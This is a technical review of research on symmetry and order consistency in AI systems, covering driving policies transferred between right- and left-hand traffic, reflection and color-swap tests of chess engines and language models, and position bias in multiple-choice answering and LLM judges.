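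For example, suppose the original policy steers left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. If the new policy swaps these probabilities, D is about 1.8. If it instead steers left with probability 0.001, D is about 5.9. The penalty thus allows the new policy to favor a different action but discourages it from ruling out what the original would have done. The old behavior usually still works for braking or following another car, so there is little reason to change it in those cases.

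After a billion simulated steps, which took 72 GPU-hours, the Boston policy's success rate in Singapore rose sharply, to between 87% and 94%, depending on which stage of training Wang and colleagues took the policy from. The Singapore policy's failure rate in Boston fell from 63.3% to 13.6%. In the scene with the head-on crash, all four cars now kept right and reached their goals. A policy that learned from human driving in Singapore and then from self-play there did only slightly better than NOMAD.

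Self-play could hide a mistake about the driving side, because cars that all keep to the wrong side can still pass each other safely. Copies of one policy might therefore settle on a convention that works only among themselves. To test this, Wang and colleagues mixed cars from five separate training runs. The success rates hardly changed, so the runs had evidently not settled on conflicting conventions.

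They also trained a policy by self-play in Boston alone, then tested it in Singapore. It did better than the policy that had only copied people, but much worse than NOMAD. They concluded that what a policy learns from self-play is largely specific to the city where it trained.

### Right-hand training, left-hand driving

Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *TerraZero*. They trained policies entirely by self-play, from random weights and with no human driving data. Their simulator takes its roads from real or synthetic maps and fills them with generated traffic, parked cars, roadworks and pedestrians. It also varies how each car handles and how much each part of the reward counts.

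A policy trained only on maps of US cities, where traffic keeps right, had a realism score of 0.747 in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. A policy whose training maps included Singapore scored 0.748. Realism measures how closely the simulated cars' speeds, distances from each other and positions on the road match those of recorded drivers. Policies trained only on right-hand roads also did about as well in Singapore as the policy whose training included it on a safety score, which covers problems including collisions and driving against the direction of traffic.

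Wu and colleagues infer that the policy follows the local lanes instead of a memorized direction. This is plausible because the policy receives up to 200 nearby road segments, each with its direction relative to the car, so it can distinguish the lanes that run the same way as the car.

The reward also encourages the policy to use this information. At each step, it subtracts α|θ|, where θ is the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the nearest lane. The weight α varies from car to car and averages about 0.0126. A car going the wrong way has θ = π, so it loses about

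0.0126 × 3.14 = 0.04

per step. With ten steps a second, this comes to 0.4 per second, while reaching a goal earns 1.

Wu and colleagues call the left-hand driving "emergent" and say that it appeared without explicit supervision. Nobody told the policy to keep left, but the map gives the direction of every lane, and the reward penalizes driving against it. The policy seems to have learned to follow the lane directions it is given, which is less surprising than working out the rule for itself but is what a car should do.

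The evidence for this has some gaps. Each score comes from only about 100 scenes. The cars in the realism test start where recorded cars were, already on the correct side, and drive for eight seconds, so in many scenes they only need to stay in their lane. Choosing the correct lane after a turn is harder, but the average score doesn't separate turns from other driving. Realism scores can also fall only slightly when performance drops a lot. In the NOMAD experiments, the Boston policy's success rate in Singapore was 13 points below that of the local policy, but its realism was only 0.022 lower.

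A more direct test would reverse the lane directions on the map and leave the shape of the road unchanged. A policy that follows the lanes should then switch sides.

Both research groups tried self-play on right-hand roads, so self-play alone can't explain why TerraZero transferred better. The policies differed in several other ways:

| | Behavior cloning in Boston | Cloning, then self-play in Boston | TerraZero on US maps |
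|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from | Recorded human driving | Human driving, then its own | Its own driving |
| Traffic scenes | Recorded | Recorded | Generated |
| Car handling | Fixed | Fixed | Varied |
| Penalty for facing against the lane | No | No | Yes |
| Result in Singapore | 42% success, against 55% for a local policy | Better than cloning, well below NOMAD | Realism 0.747, against 0.748 with Singapore in training |

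TerraZero policies trained only on Las Vegas, or only on five synthetic towns, transferred nearly as well as the others, so training in several cities doesn't seem to explain the transfer. The remaining possible explanations are the lane penalty, the varied traffic and handling, and the lack of human habits to unlearn. Wu and colleagues credit the combination of varied handling and their reward design, but neither group tested these factors separately.

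Both systems also receive the lanes directly from a map. A car that had to work out lane directions from camera images could get them wrong, even if it was good at following lanes.

### Flipped pictures of American roads

For a policy that does use a camera, flipping the training pictures looks like a cheap way to prepare for the other side of the road. Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, tried this with two networks that predict a steering angle from a picture: PilotNet, which is fairly small, and ResNet, which is deeper. They trained each network on US driving, with the pictures either unchanged or flipped. They then fine-tuned some of the networks on 30,000 pictures from about five hours of highway driving in Queensland, Australia. These are the mean squared errors on Australian highways:

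| Training | PilotNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| US pictures | 343.59 | 359.57 |
| Flipped US pictures | 930.03 | 824.27 |
| US pictures, then Australian | 4.17 | 4.18 |
| Flipped US pictures, then Australian | 3.51 | 3.88 |

Without fine-tuning on Australian pictures, training on the flipped US pictures more than doubled the error. With fine-tuning, training first on flipped pictures cut the error by 15.83% for PilotNet and 7.18% for ResNet compared with training first on ordinary US pictures. These percentages are for squared error, so the reduction in degrees is smaller. PilotNet's typical error fell from about 2.0 degrees to 1.9. Nearly all the improvement came from the Australian pictures, since PilotNet's typical error without them was at least 18 degrees.

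Mehraban and colleagues blame the poor result with flipped pictures alone on mirrored signs, text and other features that don't reverse properly. A simpler explanation, the same one as for the flipped pictures in Procgen, may be that the steering angles weren't reversed. They describe flipping the pictures but don't mention reversing the angles. If the angles stayed the same, the networks learned to steer the wrong way.

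The results fit this explanation fairly well. When trained only on flipped pictures, PilotNet and ResNet predicted steering angles that correlated negatively with the correct ones (−0.47 and −0.55, respectively), so they tended to steer in the opposite direction. Backward lettering would more likely make the steering erratic than reverse it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because PilotNet's correlation was also slightly negative (−0.18) after training on the unflipped pictures.

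Mehraban and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the picture influenced the prediction. In PilotNet, the left side of the road accounted for 25% of the influence after training on ordinary US pictures and 75% after training on flipped ones. Training on flipped pictures had shifted the influence to the side that the researchers consider more important in Australia, yet the network's steering predictions were worse. None of these networks controlled a car, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement after fine-tuning would help a car stay in its lane.

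### Turning left and right indoors

A preference for one direction can also appear in agents that follow written directions through a building. In *Navigating the Nuances* (2024), Wang, Wu and colleagues tested such agents in virtual copies of real buildings, telling them to turn left or right from the same starting point. ScaleVLN, an agent trained for this kind of navigation, succeeded 18.23 percentage points more often on right turns than on left turns, or 35 more times in 192 attempts. All the agents with such training did much worse when they had to make both turns correctly from the same starting point. Agents that used GPT models without this training showed little bias. The trained agents probably do not ignore the words "left" and "right". In *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2021), Zhu, Qi and colleagues flipped some of the views but kept the instructions the same, and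 the success rates of six earlier agents fell by 30 to 59%, though newer agents may behave differently.

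## Chess: the same position reflected, for engines and language models

A chess test can isolate one cause more easily than a driving test. Mirroring a Boston street changes the driving side but leaves many other differences between Boston and Singapore. The rules of chess are exact, so a tester can work out which changes to a position leave its value the same. The best programs also play far better than any person, so testing them can show whether great skill rules out the mistakes that a reflection test catches.

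Most of these tests examine a program's evaluation of a position, which is a number showing who is winning and by how much. That number should not change when the board is reflected.

### Which changes keep the value the same

The value of a position is the result when both sides play perfectly. Three kinds of change preserve it, under different conditions:

- A left-right reflection swaps the a-file (the leftmost column) with the h-file, the b-file with the g-file, and so on. It preserves the value if neither side can still castle. Castling moves the king and a rook together from their starting squares. The white king starts on e1, and reflection puts it on d1, where the rules don't let it castle.
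- A rotation by 180° moves each piece to the opposite square (a1 to h8, for example) and keeps its color. It preserves the value only if there are also no pawns, because white pawns move up the board and black pawns move down. Quarter turns, top-to-bottom flips and diagonal flips have the same restriction.
- A color swap flips the board from top to bottom, changes the color of every piece and gives the move to the other player. It works for any position, as long as the castling rights change hands too. If the program scores positions from White's point of view, the sign should reverse, so +200 becomes −200.

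Here is a small position with each change applied:

| | White | Black | To move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | King g1, rook a1 | King g8, pawns f7, g7, h7 | White | White mates with the rook on a8 |
| Left-right reflection | King b1, rook h1 | King b8, pawns a7, b7, c7 | White | White mates with the rook on h8 |
| Color swap | King g1, pawns f2, g2, h2 | King g8, rook a8 | Black | Black mates with the rook on a1 |
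| 180° rotation | King b8, rook h8 | King b1, pawns a2, b2, c2 | White | Black wins |

In the original, the black king can't escape the rook because its own pawns are in the way. The reflection and the color swap keep this pattern. The rotation breaks it by putting the black pawns one step from promotion. If White gives check from h1, the pawn on c2 blocks the check by promoting to a queen on c1.

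### Testing without a known answer

Nobody knows the exact value of most chess positions, and no person plays well enough to check a top engine's evaluations. Software testers call this the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing, which dates from the 1990s, gets around it by running a program on related inputs and checking a relation that the correct outputs must satisfy. Fluri and colleagues write such a rule as

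P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Here f is the model, P is a relation between the inputs and Q is a relation between the outputs. For a reflection test, P could be "x₂ is the mirror image of x₁, and neither side can castle", and Q could be "the two scores are equal".

The test can also use rules other than symmetry. If a player has only one legal move, making that move can't change who is winning, so the scores before and after it should agree. The method also works outside chess. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it would not. The two should add up to 1, but in 10.9% of 175 pairs the sum was off by more than 0.2.

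### Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that plays at a superhuman level. It combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations to produce a score from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a certain win).

Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 positions without pawns or castling rights, each with the same four pieces for both sides. Leela evaluated each position and its seven rotations and reflections, searching 400 nodes (positions examined) each time. The researchers recorded the largest gap between the eight scores. They also tested color swaps and forced moves on 400,000 positions from master-level games.

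| Gap in score | Rotations and reflections | Forced move | Color swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | 20.2% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| Above 0.1 | 6.1% | 0.4% | 0.07% |
| Above 0.25 | 0.6% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Above 0.5 | 0.09% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Above 0.75 | 0.02% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Most of the gaps are small, and the 20.2% overstates the effect of any one reflection because it counts the largest gap among several. But about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%) have a gap of more than 0.5, half the distance from a draw to a certain win, between boards that a novice could see are equivalent.

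The color swap caused far less trouble. One likely reason is that engines of this type turn the board so that the network's input is always from the perspective of the player to move, which makes a position and its color swap almost identical as inputs. The positions also came from real games, so they were probably more like the ones Leela was trained on.

More search reduces failures, but slowly. Fluri and colleagues tested this by checking whether Leela's score stayed about the same after its own recommended move, as it should. An eightfold increase in search, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the gap between scores. For rotated and reflected boards, they used a different sample and a search of 1,600 nodes, and still found gaps above 0.5 in 0.05% of positions.

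Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare failures, so the researchers also used a genetic algorithm to search for positions that Leela scored differently after a 180° rotation. The algorithm keeps the positions with the largest gaps in score, exchanges pieces between them, makes small random changes and repeats. Each evaluation used 1,600 nodes. In the first run, 0.09% of the positions had gaps above 0.75, compared with 0.01% with random sampling. This ninefold difference is rough, because 0.01% of the 50,000 positions tested is only about five. The algorithm found fewer small gaps than random sampling did, as expected from a search for large ones.

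A superhuman engine can therefore have rare but large inconsistencies, since it can win nearly all its games while misjudging one position in a thousand. Positions with eight pieces and no pawns are uncommon in real games, so these particular errors may seldom affect a result. But large inconsistencies can also occur in ordinary positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move its estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

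### The dispute over Stockfish

There has been disagreement about what such inconsistencies mean in Stockfish, the most widely used engine. Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) tested version 15 on more than 40,000 positions and found deviations under every relation they tried, including reflections and color swaps. They presented the deviations as possible faults in the program.

*Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment and got similar results. After a color swap, 10.5% of positions had scores that differed by more than 100 centipawns (the value of one pawn) and also by a large proportion. But the original study used a search depth of only 10 half-moves, which strong players consider much too shallow, and many of its positions were random arrangements, endgames or checkmate puzzles.

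Searching 20 half-moves deep made little difference on the original positions, and violations under the color swap became more common. But on positions from real games, the deeper search removed most of the deviations. In 21,000 positions from Lichess, the evaluations of a board and its reflection almost never differed by more than 30 centipawns. In another sample of 200 real positions, the disagreements stopped beyond some search depth in every position.

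Disagreements can appear and then disappear as Stockfish searches deeper. In a position from a Magnus Carlsen game, it gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns. It should have given Black the same advantage in the color-swapped position, but at depth 20 it gave Black 2.17. The scores had agreed closely at every depth from 12 to 19, and they agreed again from 25 to 30.

Martin and colleagues traced the cause to the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves, which changes when the board is reflected. To save time, the engine skips lines of play that can't beat what it has already found, so what it skips depends on what it looked at first. When they forced the engine to use matching orders for both boards, more than 95% of the differences in random positions disappeared at depth 10. At depth 20, only about 10% disappeared completely, although around half shrank to less than 0.4 pawns. The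 reflection test had therefore mostly detected an effect of move order on the search, not a preference for one side of the board.

They call this a feature because making the move order symmetric would slow the engine down without improving its play. That is reasonable for someone who runs a long search to choose a move, but a person who stopped at depth 20 in the Carlsen position would have seen a misleading evaluation.

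Fluri and colleagues also found that the amount of search mattered a great deal. They tested Stockfish 15.1 with its modern neural evaluation and with an older evaluation handwritten by experts. To match Leela's strength, the older version needed about 4.1 million nodes and the modern one needed 81,000. At those settings, the older version was more consistent on rotated and reflected boards, with gaps above 0.5 in 0.4% of positions, compared with 1.8% for the modern version. When the older version searched only 81,000 nodes, it had such gaps in 6.9% of positions.

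### Six language models

Language models can evaluate chess positions too, though much less well than engines. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested six of them in late November 2025. The models received each position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), a line of text that lists the board row by row from the top. Capital letters stand for White's pieces, lower-case letters for Black's, and digits for runs of empty squares. The first position in the small table above is

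`6k1/5ppp/8/8/8/8/8/R5K1`

Hu and colleagues used 500 pairs of positions in each test. They prompted for a score in centipawns from White's point of view, or no score if the position was illegal. They called a pair consistent if the two scores, after reversing the sign for a color swap, were within 300 centipawns of each other, roughly the value of a knight or bishop. This standard is lenient, since a difference that large often changes who should win.

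A fourth test gave the same position once in FEN and once as a list in plain English of where each piece stood. These are the shares of consistent pairs:

| Model | Left-right reflection | Color swap | FEN and plain English | 180° rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 76.0% | 77.4% | 93.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.2% | 71.0% | 97.4% | 2.8% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 71.0% | 50.0% | 88.2% | 9.0% |
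| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.2% | 75.4% | 94.4% | 3.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 42.8% | 34.0% | 54.2% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.2% | 32.2% | 59.8% | 3.6% |

Even the best three models failed on about a quarter of the reflected pairs, and every model failed on nearly all the rotated ones. Some pairs weren't perfectly equivalent, because in 349 of the reflected pairs and 223 of the rotated ones, the original position allowed castling and the transformed one did not. But Hu and colleagues kept only pairs whose two positions Stockfish scored within 80 centipawns of each other, so the difference in castling probably explains few of the gaps above 300.

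A model can evaluate a chess position accurately and still be inconsistent when the colors are swapped. In one example, Stockfish scored the original position at −447 and the swapped version at +425. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave −450 for both, which was close to Stockfish's score for the original but had the wrong sign for the swapped version. DeepSeek Chat gave −150 and +150, which was consistent but far from Stockfish's score both times.

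### How averages hid the failures

Another summary of the results is the average gap between the two scores in a pair. For rotation, this average is very misleading because it can include only pairs in which the model gave both positions an ordinary score, and the models differed greatly in how often they did that.

In some of the other pairs, at least one score had an absolute value above 10,000 centipawns, which the prompt reserved for a forced checkmate, although Stockfish had found no forced checkmate in any of these positions. In the rest, the model gave no score for at least one position, or the call failed.

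| Model | Consistent | Gap above 300 | Checkmate score | No score | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 14 | 352 | 9 | 125 | 2,531 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 32 | 274 | 178 | 627 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 45 | 42 | 68 | 345 | 726 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8 | 24 | 258 | 210 | 997 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 32 | 178 | 272 | 855 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 53 | 51 | 9 | 387 | 1,047 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each gave consistent scores to about 3% of the 500 pairs. Claude looks four times as consistent by the average gap because it usually failed by announcing a checkmate or giving no score, and the average left most of those failures out. GPT-5.1 usually gave two ordinary scores that disagreed, so its failures counted towards the average.

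The same thing happened on a smaller scale with reflection. Kimi K2 Turbo had the smallest average gap, 95 centipawns, but it left 109 of the 500 pairs unanswered, many probably because of limits on how fast the researchers could send requests. It therefore had a lower share of consistent pairs than two models with larger average gaps.

### Legal positions called illegal

The six models together gave no score for 1,367 of the 3,000 rotated positions, compared with 355 of the same positions before rotation. In 1,324 of the 1,367 cases, the stated reason was that the position was illegal or impossible. In 818, the model reported more than one king for one side, although every position had exactly one king of each color. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, reported white kings on both d1 and e1.

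The notation suggests why rotation is so much harder than reflection. Without its pawns, the position in the small table and its two transformed versions are:

- Original: `6k1/8/8/8/8/8/8/R5K1`
- Left-right reflection: `1k6/8/8/8/8/8/8/1K5R`
- 180° rotation: `1K5R/8/8/8/8/8/8/1k6`

Reflection reverses the FEN text within each row, but Black's pieces still come first, as they do in most games. Rotation reverses the whole line and puts White's pieces first. In 444 of the 500 rotated positions, the white king stood on one of the two rows nearest Black's side, where it rarely goes in a real game while many pieces are left. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models have learned how FEN usually looks and misread it when it differs.

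The prompt may have contributed. It instructed the models to check for illegal positions first, and "multiple kings of the same color" was the first fault on its list. A model confused by the text could have simply reported that fault. But the prompt can't be the whole cause, because it was the same before rotation, when the models failed to give a score far less often.

The models were also poor at recognizing positions that really were illegal. In a separate test of 500 such positions, the share they rejected ranged from 44.2% for DeepSeek Chat to 96.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When a white pawn stood on the first row, where it can never be, DeepSeek Chat gave White a winning score of 10,000.

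### Misreading, unfamiliarity and chance

The invented kings are good evidence that many failures begin when the model reads the position, before it judges who is winning. FEN is awkward for language models because they process text in chunks, called tokens, that don't line up with the squares of the board. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) describes this as a known problem and avoids it by adding a list of the pieces and legal moves to each prompt. Nobody seems to have tried adding such a list for rotated positions. The plain-English test used only positions from the openings of real games, whose FEN the models could mostly read correctly.

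Misreading and unfamiliarity are hard to separate, since a model may misread a line of text because it has rarely met anything like it. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, show how much unfamiliarity can matter without any rotation. They asked models for the best move in 500 positions of each of three kinds. These are the shares of illegal moves in March 2026, with each model's reasoning at its lowest setting:

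| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Well known from master games | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Reached by 20 random half-moves | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Pieces placed at random | 51.6% | 72.0% |

The rules are the same in all three kinds of position, so a model that had fully learned them shouldn't break them more often when the board looks strange. Claude's figures include many answers that weren't written as valid moves, so they overstate how often it misunderstood the rules. The rotated positions in the earlier study were unusual even before rotation, because Hu and colleagues made them by playing random moves and then removing all the pawns. But the number of unscored positions nearly quadrupled after rotation, so the odd starting positions explain only part of the failure.

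Chance might also account for some of the failures under reflection, though it is very unlikely to explain hundreds of reports of extra kings. Hu and colleagues sent each position only once, so they couldn't measure the noise floor, which is how much a model's answers differ when it receives the same position twice. They used the setting that makes answers least random, but some variation usually remains. The plain-English test gives a rough idea of how much. Kimi K2 Turbo scored both versions of a position in 441 pairs, and the two scores never differed by more than 300 centipawns. Chance evidently caused few gaps that large in ordinary opening positions, at least for Kimi, but it could cause more in stranger positions.

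### Whether reasoning would help

Of the six models, only Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned in writing before answering, and it had the lowest consistency under reflection. This isn't a fair test of whether reasoning improves consistency, because Gemini differs from the other models in many other ways, and 144 of its calls reached the limit of 8,000 tokens without producing an answer.

Pleiss and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning in September and October 2025. They measured how many centipawns each move lost compared with the best one, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. With pieces placed at random, more reasoning cut the average loss by 65%, to 299 centipawns, which is about the value of a knight. In well-known positions, it cut the loss by 77%, to 12 centipawns.

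It also used about 17,000 tokens per random position, more than twice the limit Hu and colleagues set. A reasoning model might do considerably better on rotated boards if it had enough tokens to write out where each piece is.

Results from 2026 don't settle the question. *Game Arena* (2026), a September study of models playing each other, gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview a chess rating of 1325 on its own scale, against 1009 for o3 and 933 for GPT-5.2. It also records how often the models retried after an illegal or badly written move. But neither *Game Arena* nor Pleiss and colleagues tested reflected positions, so these figures measure skill and rule-following, not consistency. To separate the explanations, a tester could give one model the same rotated positions with reasoning on and off, in FEN and as a list of pieces, and repeat each request several times.

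## Language models choosing between reordered answers

A rotated chess board gives a language model unfamiliar text to read, so a tester can't easily tell a reading error from a bad habit. Reordering a list of answers reduces this problem because the wording of each answer stays the same. If the model then picks a different answer, the cause is either the order or chance.

Researchers mostly use two set-ups. In one, a model answers the same multiple-choice question several times, with the correct answer at A, then at B and so on, and the researchers compare its accuracy at each place. In the other, a model acts as a judge. It reads two responses to the same request and says which is better, then gets them again in the opposite order. A judge that says "the first one" both times has preferred each response once, so its verdict has flipped. (Developers often use such judges instead of people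 to grade the output of other models, so flipped verdicts can change which model looks better.)

The two set-ups measure slightly different things, since a gap in accuracy shows a general preference for one place, while a flip rate counts every changed choice. Suppose a model knows the answer to 70% of the questions and picks A whenever it doesn't know. Its accuracy is 100% when the correct answer is at A and 70% when it is anywhere else, a gap of 30 points. If it guessed at random among the four options instead, its accuracy would be 77.5% at every place and the gap would be zero, although many of its answers would change between runs.

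The main findings date from 2023. Studies from that year, recounted in *Maya a1* (Khan and Logesh, 2026), found that models preferred particular letters or positions, that reordering the options changed accuracy by several points, and that models acting as judges favored the first response they saw. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that earlier studies of judges found flip rates of 25% to 50%.

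### A preference for a place or for a letter

In an ordinary multiple-choice test, the first option is always labeled A, so a model that favors A could be favoring either the letter or the first position. Moving the correct answer to other positions doesn't show which, because its letter changes with its position.

One way to distinguish a preference for an option's position from a preference for its number is to number the options backwards. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, did this with long lists, and the models still favoured options near the top, which suggests a preference for position.

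Another way is to remove the option letters, which Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) tried in *SCOPE* with Claude 3 Haiku, an older model. Removing the letters or shuffling the options made the model's choices more even across the four positions. Doing both made them the most even, but accuracy fell from 67.6% to 23.8%, about what guessing gives. Something more basic had evidently gone wrong in that condition, so that result is weak evidence about bias.

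Khan and Logesh ran a cleaner test on Laya, a small model that takes a question with its options and returns a probability for each option in a single step, without writing text. They gave every option the same description and assigned the letters to places at random, so the options differed only in place and letter. With twelve options, an even split would give each place 8.3% of the probability, but the most favored place got 18% and the least favored got 4%. To make the split even, 22% of the probability would have to move between places, and 13% between letters. With three options, both figures were about 6%. Laya therefore has a preference for certain places and for certain letters, and the place preference is stronger in long lists.

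### Moving the correct answer from A to D

The broadest recent test of multiple-choice order comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They used MMLU, a set of about 14,000 exam questions in 57 subjects, each with four options. They ran every question four times, with the correct answer at A, B, C and D in turn. Their measure is the difference between the best and the worst place:

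Δ = max(accuracy at A, B, C, D) − min(accuracy at A, B, C, D)

The eight models range from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, to DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion. Each model either answered directly or first reasoned step by step in writing, and it did so both without and with five worked examples in the prompt. These are the gaps in English, in percentage points:

| Model | Direct | Direct, with examples | Step by step | Step by step, with examples |
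|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

With worked examples, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. Without them, its largest gap was 15.3 points, so the examples made the bias much worse. Li and colleagues point out that the correct answers in such examples may not be evenly spread over the letters.

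The paper concludes that larger models are less biased. The smallest model's results clearly support this, but the rest of the table is less consistent. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4 both had larger gaps than Qwen3-8B when answering directly. Step-by-step reasoning had a more consistent effect, reducing the gap in most models. GPT-5.2 was the exception, with gaps ranging from 2.2 to 8.1, the largest when reasoning was combined with worked examples.

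The gap can also shrink without the habit getting weaker. If the model that picks A whenever it is stuck came to know 95% of the answers, its gap would fall from 30 points to 5, but it would still pick A every time it was stuck. Larger models know more of the answers, which may explain some of the improvement with size.

Li and colleagues repeated the step-by-step test in four more languages:

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
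|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

The other languages had 1,425 questions each, so chance alone could easily produce a 1- or 2-point gap. DeepSeek-V4's gap is close to that in every language. GPT-5.2's 20.8-point gap in Chinese is far larger, and Li and colleagues don't explain it. A model can evidently pass this test in English and fail it badly in another language, and the failures don't follow an obvious pattern. Qwen3-32B did worst in Arabic, while the similar-sized Qwen3-30B did worst in Japanese.

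The effect nearly disappeared when DeepSeek-V3.2 used its thinking mode, which makes it reason at length before answering. Its accuracy was then about the same wherever the correct answer appeared. DeepSeek-V4 already had little bias without thinking mode, and turning it on slightly lowered the model's accuracy, perhaps because it overthought easy questions. Li and colleagues call thinking models almost immune to the effect, but they tested only these two, both from the same company.

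The researchers also placed the document that answers a question among 19 others and varied its position. Accuracy was usually best when the document came first or last, whereas in the multiple-choice test only the first position tended to be best. The gaps between positions were small, averaging 8.0 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.2 for GPT-5.2. With only 500 questions per language, chance could account for much of the smaller gaps.

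This test suggests why reasoning helps. Li and colleagues looked at 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking on. In about two thirds of them, the model compared documents that contradicted each other, or found the relevant one, only when thinking was on.

### Lists of up to 160 candidates

In practice, models face lists much longer than four options, such as search results or possible diagnoses. Lin and colleagues gave models from the Qwen3, Gemma, Llama and Phi families between 5 and 160 candidates, only one of which was correct. Accuracy fell as the list grew in every task they tried.

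Longer lists also make the prompt longer, so the researchers tested whether length alone caused the loss by adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text. Llama-3.1-8B did no worse at ranking passages in HotpotQA, but its accuracy on a diagnosis task based on hospital records fell by 8.5 points from 56%. Length therefore explains some of the loss in the diagnosis task and none in HotpotQA.

Part of the loss arises because the models favored candidates near the top of the list. As the list grew longer, this tendency became stronger, and the models had more trouble picking a correct answer near the end. To see how this happens, Lin and colleagues took lists of 80 candidates and found the wrong candidate that Llama-3.1-8B rated highest when the correct answer was missing. They then inserted the correct answer at different positions. The later it appeared, the more often the model still chose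 the wrong candidate.

They also tracked a margin, the score of the correct answer minus the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer. Each score is the log-probability that the model writes that candidate's number as its answer. The margin shrank in longer lists and sometimes became negative, mostly because the correct answer's score fell. The wrong candidates' scores stayed fairly stable.

Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy here but barely reduced the drift, which seems to contradict the result for thinking models. The two tests are far apart, though. Lin and colleagues ran this comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that writes short chains of reasoning, and a list of 160 candidates demands many more comparisons than a list of four. How a large thinking model would do on such lists is a separate question. (Splitting the list into small groups, or combining the answers from several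 orders, helped a good deal.)

### Two studies of judges that seem to disagree

In October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff found in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that position bias had almost disappeared from current language models used as judges. In November, however, Zarei, Chang and colleagues found in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* that swapping two summaries flipped between 24% and 53% of verdicts.

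Lukassen and colleagues used 439 pairs of responses to real user requests, with one response in each pair already labelled as better. They sent each pair twice in the same order and once swapped, and calculated

excess = share of verdicts changed by the swap − share changed by repetition

A judge's excess is the percentage of verdicts it changes after the answers are swapped, minus the percentage it changes when the same comparison is simply repeated, which is the noise floor. For example, a judge that changes 14% of its verdicts after a swap and 9% after a repetition has an excess of 5 points. None of the five language models from 2026 had an excess above 6 points. The excess was 37 points for a judge from the GPT-3.5 generation and 21 points for one from the GPT-4o generation.

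Zarei and colleagues had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. They made each summary about a tenth as long as its article, because judges tend to prefer longer ones. Four judges then had to name a winner in 1,200 pairs. In one layout the article came before the two summaries, and in the other it came after them. These are the percentages of pairs, rounded:

| Judge | Layout | Verdict flipped | First summary both times | Second summary both times |
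|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Article first | 53 | 52 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Summaries first | 33 | 7 | 26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Article first | 28 | 11 | 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Summaries first | 46 | 10 | 36 |
| GPT-5-mini | Article first | 27 | 15 | 12 |
| GPT-5-mini | Summaries first | 49 | 8 | 40 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Article first | 25 | 19 | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Summaries first | 24 | 11 | 12 |

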